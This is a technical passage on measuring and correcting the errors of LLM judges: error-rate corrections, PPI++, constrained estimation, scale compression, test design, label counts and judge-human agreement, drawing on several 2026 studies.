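*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to 65,704 pairs of comments that GPT-5.4 had classified as similar or not. In a calibration set of 164 pairs, GPT-5.4 identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly classified 3 of the other 94 as similar. Three false matches are too few to estimate the FPR precisely, and it could plausibly be from 1% to 9%.

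### When error rates differ between models

Estimating the judge's error rates from one model's labeled answers and reusing them for other models saves work, but it can make a comparison worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this with Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on multiple-choice biology questions. The judge, Mistral Large, saw each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the right choice. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

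| Method | Gemma minus Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 | −17 to −8 |
| Correction with Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49 to −19 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −64 to +53 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +6 to +24 |

Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Some of these rejections may have been reasonable, since Mistral Large was asked about the reasoning, while the labels recorded only the final choice. Either way, the raw pass rates put the models in the wrong order.

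Using the same error rates for both models could not fix this, because the FPR cancels out of the comparison and the correction only divides the observed gap by TPR − FPR. That makes the gap larger but can't reverse it unless the judge is worse than chance. Separate error rates avoided the confident wrong answer, but TPR − FPR was only 0.09 for Gemma, and dividing by such a small number made the interval too wide to be useful.

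PPI++ starts from the average human label for each model. It then adjusts that average by comparing the judge's pass rate on all the answers with its pass rate on the labeled ones, and gives the adjustment less weight when the judge is poor. Here it ranked the models correctly but overestimated the gap between them.

Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's TPR − FPR for each model, with an interval for the difference between models. A large difference is a good reason not to correct the models' scores with the same error rates, but a small one doesn't make doing so safe. On maths questions, the interval for the difference in TPR − FPR included zero, yet correcting with shared error rates turned a true gap of 0.3 points between the models into −8.9, with an interval that excluded zero.

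### Constraining uncertain error rates

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar et al., 2026) estimates the judge's error rates and the model's score together. The score here is a failure rate, so the TPR is the share of failures the judge catches, and the FPR is the share of acceptable answers it wrongly flags.

Constrained maximum likelihood uses a small set of answers that both people and the judge label, and a much larger set that only the judge labels. It searches for the failure rate, TPR and FPR that make all of these labels most probable, while keeping the TPR and FPR within ranges calculated from the human-labeled answers. If the judge caught 22 of 25 labeled failures, for example, the estimated TPR must lie between about 0.77 and 0.93. The ranges are 75% credible intervals, which narrow as people label more answers.

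The restriction adds a little bias but makes the estimates vary less. In one simulation, the true failure rate was 50%, the TPR was 0.9, the FPR was 0.1, and the judge graded 10,000 answers. The table gives the standard deviation of the estimated failure rate. The figures for the constrained method come from the simulation. The others come from standard formulas, including the paper's large-sample formula for the unconstrained version.

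| Human labels | Human labels only | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10.0 points | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| 50 | 7.1 points | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 3.0 | 3.1 |

Adding the judge's verdicts, rather than the constraints, produced nearly all of the gain here. On real data, the constraints reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the competing methods, roughly the reduction that 10% more labels would give. A version that first divides the answers into three groups by the judge's confidence reduced the error by up to 23% on toxic comments and by just over 30% on unsafe chatbot answers, with the largest gains when labels were scarce.

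The method can be very inaccurate when failures are rare. With a true failure rate of 1%, a 99% accurate judge, and 25 human labels, its root-mean-square error was 12 percentage points. Human labels alone would have been off by about 2 points, and the raw judge by about 1. A sample of 25 usually contains no failures, so it gives almost no information about the TPR. The method also assumes that all answers come from one model, so each model in a comparison needs its own labels.

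### Offsets and compression in graded scores

Graded scores have no TPR or FPR, but a similar formula describes simple cases:

judge's average = a + b × human average + c

Here a is an offset applied to every model, b is how many points the judge's score rises for each point of human score, and c is an extra offset for one model.

A constant offset *a* doesn't change the ranking or the gaps between models, as long as scores don't pile up at the end of the scale. In *Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks* (2026), the judge typically scored 0.1 to 0.3 points below the human average but ranked the models in the same order.

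If b is below 1, the judge compresses the scale. Uniform compression keeps the true order but shrinks the gaps, so random error reverses close rankings more often. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, judges' scores for English learners' essays rose by only 0.29 to 0.44 levels for each one-level increase in the human label. Another human rater's scores would also have risen by less than one level, because raters disagree, but by more than 0.50.

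Uneven compression can reverse a ranking no matter how many answers the judge grades. Suppose Model A's answers all deserve a 3, while half of Model B's deserve a 2 and half deserve a 5. B is better, with an average of 3.5. If the judge scores 2s and 3s correctly but gives 3.7 to answers that deserve a 5, B's average falls to 2.85, below A's.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found signs of such a pattern in essays from a Brazilian national exam, scored from 0 to 1,000. Judges averaged 62 points above the human score on the weakest fifth of essays and 216 points below it on the strongest fifth. Part of this difference is regression to the mean, since the essays with the highest human scores include some that people overrated. The paper checked for this and found a weaker effect, but on some exams it was still too large to correct by subtracting a constant.

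Judges can also show a larger difference between two sets of outputs than a human rater does. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compared source code reconstructed from compiled programs before and after a language model cleaned it up. A judge and a human rater ranked the samples similarly (a correlation of 0.77), but the judge's scores showed an improvement 2.8 times as large as the human's. With one rater and 20 pairs, it is unclear which was closer to the truth.

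A model-specific offset c can change rankings. If two models deserve 3.6 and 3.5, an extra 0.2 points for the second puts it first. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimates this offset for a judge's own answers by comparing the judge's scores with independent reference scores. Without reference scores, a high score could mean either favoritism or a better answer.

### Testing designs on your own task

Published results can suggest which designs to try, but a developer needs to test them on a sample of the answers the judge will grade. The sample should include answers from every model in the comparison, because the judge's errors may differ from model to model. At least two people should label each answer independently, without seeing the judge's grade. They should keep their original labels even if they later agree on a final one, because measuring human agreement requires the originals.

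If the task has reference answers, someone should check them before labeling starts, so that the human labelers and the judge don't both repeat errors in the references.

The next step is to test every combination of the two design choices. A prompt with or without a reference, paired with a yes/no verdict, a five-point scale or a ten-point scale, gives six designs. Everything else, including the judge model, should stay the same. On 300 answers this takes 1,800 judge calls, which usually cost far less than the human labels.

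The six designs need a common measure that reflects how the developer will use the grades. For a pass/fail decision, that could be balanced accuracy, with the cutoff on each graded scale fixed in advance. For choosing the better of two answers, it could be how often the answer people prefer gets the higher score, with tied scores counted as half right.

Comparing two designs on the same answers calls for a paired interval. One way to get it is to draw 300 answers at random from the 300, allowing repeats, and calculate the difference between the designs on that draw. Each answer keeps its human labels and all its grades. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. If several models answered the same question, each draw should select whole questions with all their answers.

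Hard items need to be checked separately, because a design can look good overall when most of the sample is easy. A question can usefully be counted as hard if the judge model answers it incorrectly itself, since Krumdick and colleagues found that judges without reference answers did barely better than chance on such questions.

When six designs are compared, the best one's lead is also partly due to luck. Testing that design on a second set of labeled answers, kept out of the comparison, gives a fairer estimate of its accuracy.

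### How many labels to collect

A measured accuracy of 85% has a margin of error of about ±7 points with 100 labeled answers and ±5 with 200. Testing two designs on separate samples would take about 685 labeled answers per design for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 85% and 90% accuracy.

Testing both designs on the same answers usually takes far fewer labels than testing each on separate answers. Answers that both designs grade correctly, or both grade wrongly, don't affect the difference in their accuracy, so the number of labels needed depends on how often exactly one design is right.

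| Exactly one design is right on | Labeled answers needed |
|---|---|
| 22% of answers (unrelated errors) | 690 |
| 15% | 470 |
| 10% | 310 |
| 7% | 220 |

Two designs with the same judge model will probably share many errors, so 200 to 500 labels is a reasonable plan for detecting a five-point difference between them. Estimating the FPR takes more labels, because only wrong answers count toward it. If 80% of the answers are correct, a sample of 300 labeled answers includes only 60 wrong ones, and an estimated FPR of 0.20 has a margin of error of ±10 points.

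### Comparing the judge with human raters

The last step is to check whether the judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *Judge's Verdict*, three annotators graded each of 1,994 answers against a reference as 0, 0.5 or 1, and 54 judges graded the same answers. The study calculated each judge's kappa with each annotator separately and averaged the three values, so the judge got no advantage from being compared with the annotators' consensus.

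The study first required judges to reach a correlation of 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 did. It then called a judge human-like if its kappa was within one standard deviation of the average kappa between humans. Of the 36, 23 were within this range and another four were above it.

The standard for calling a judge human-like is loose, because a judge can meet it with a kappa below the overall human average of 0.801. The human-like judges' kappas ranged from 0.753 to 0.806 in the full results, although the paper's text gives 0.781 to 0.816. Only five of the 54 judges matched or exceeded the human average. The cutoff is also unreliable because it uses a standard deviation calculated from only three pairs of annotators.

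The study argues that correlation alone is not enough because it misses constant offsets, but in its own results a correlation cutoff of 0.825 would have selected the same 27 judges. The reference answer and three-grade scale may have left judges little room for a constant offset. A ten-point or hundred-point scale leaves much more room, so the check should then also include the absolute-agreement ICC.
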